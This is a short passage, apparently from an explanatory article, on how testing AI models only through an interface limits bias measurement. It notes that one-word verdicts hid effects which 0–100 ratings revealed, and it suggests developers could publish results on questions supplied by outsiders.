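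Testing models through an interface also limits what can be measured. Six of the seven models returned no token probabilities, so AlDahoul and Zaki asked for a rating from 0 to 100 instead. They could not change the sampling settings on Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. When they asked for a one-word verdict, the answers from Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed even in response to a record of false posts, so the verdicts could not show whether jobs influenced these models. The ratings did change in response to the record, so anyone who used only verdicts would have taken the measure's insensitivity as evidence that the models were unbiased.

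A developer could fill the gap without releasing any weights by publishing results on questions that outsiders supply. It could test either the base model prompted with worked examples, or the old and new base models after the same post-training.
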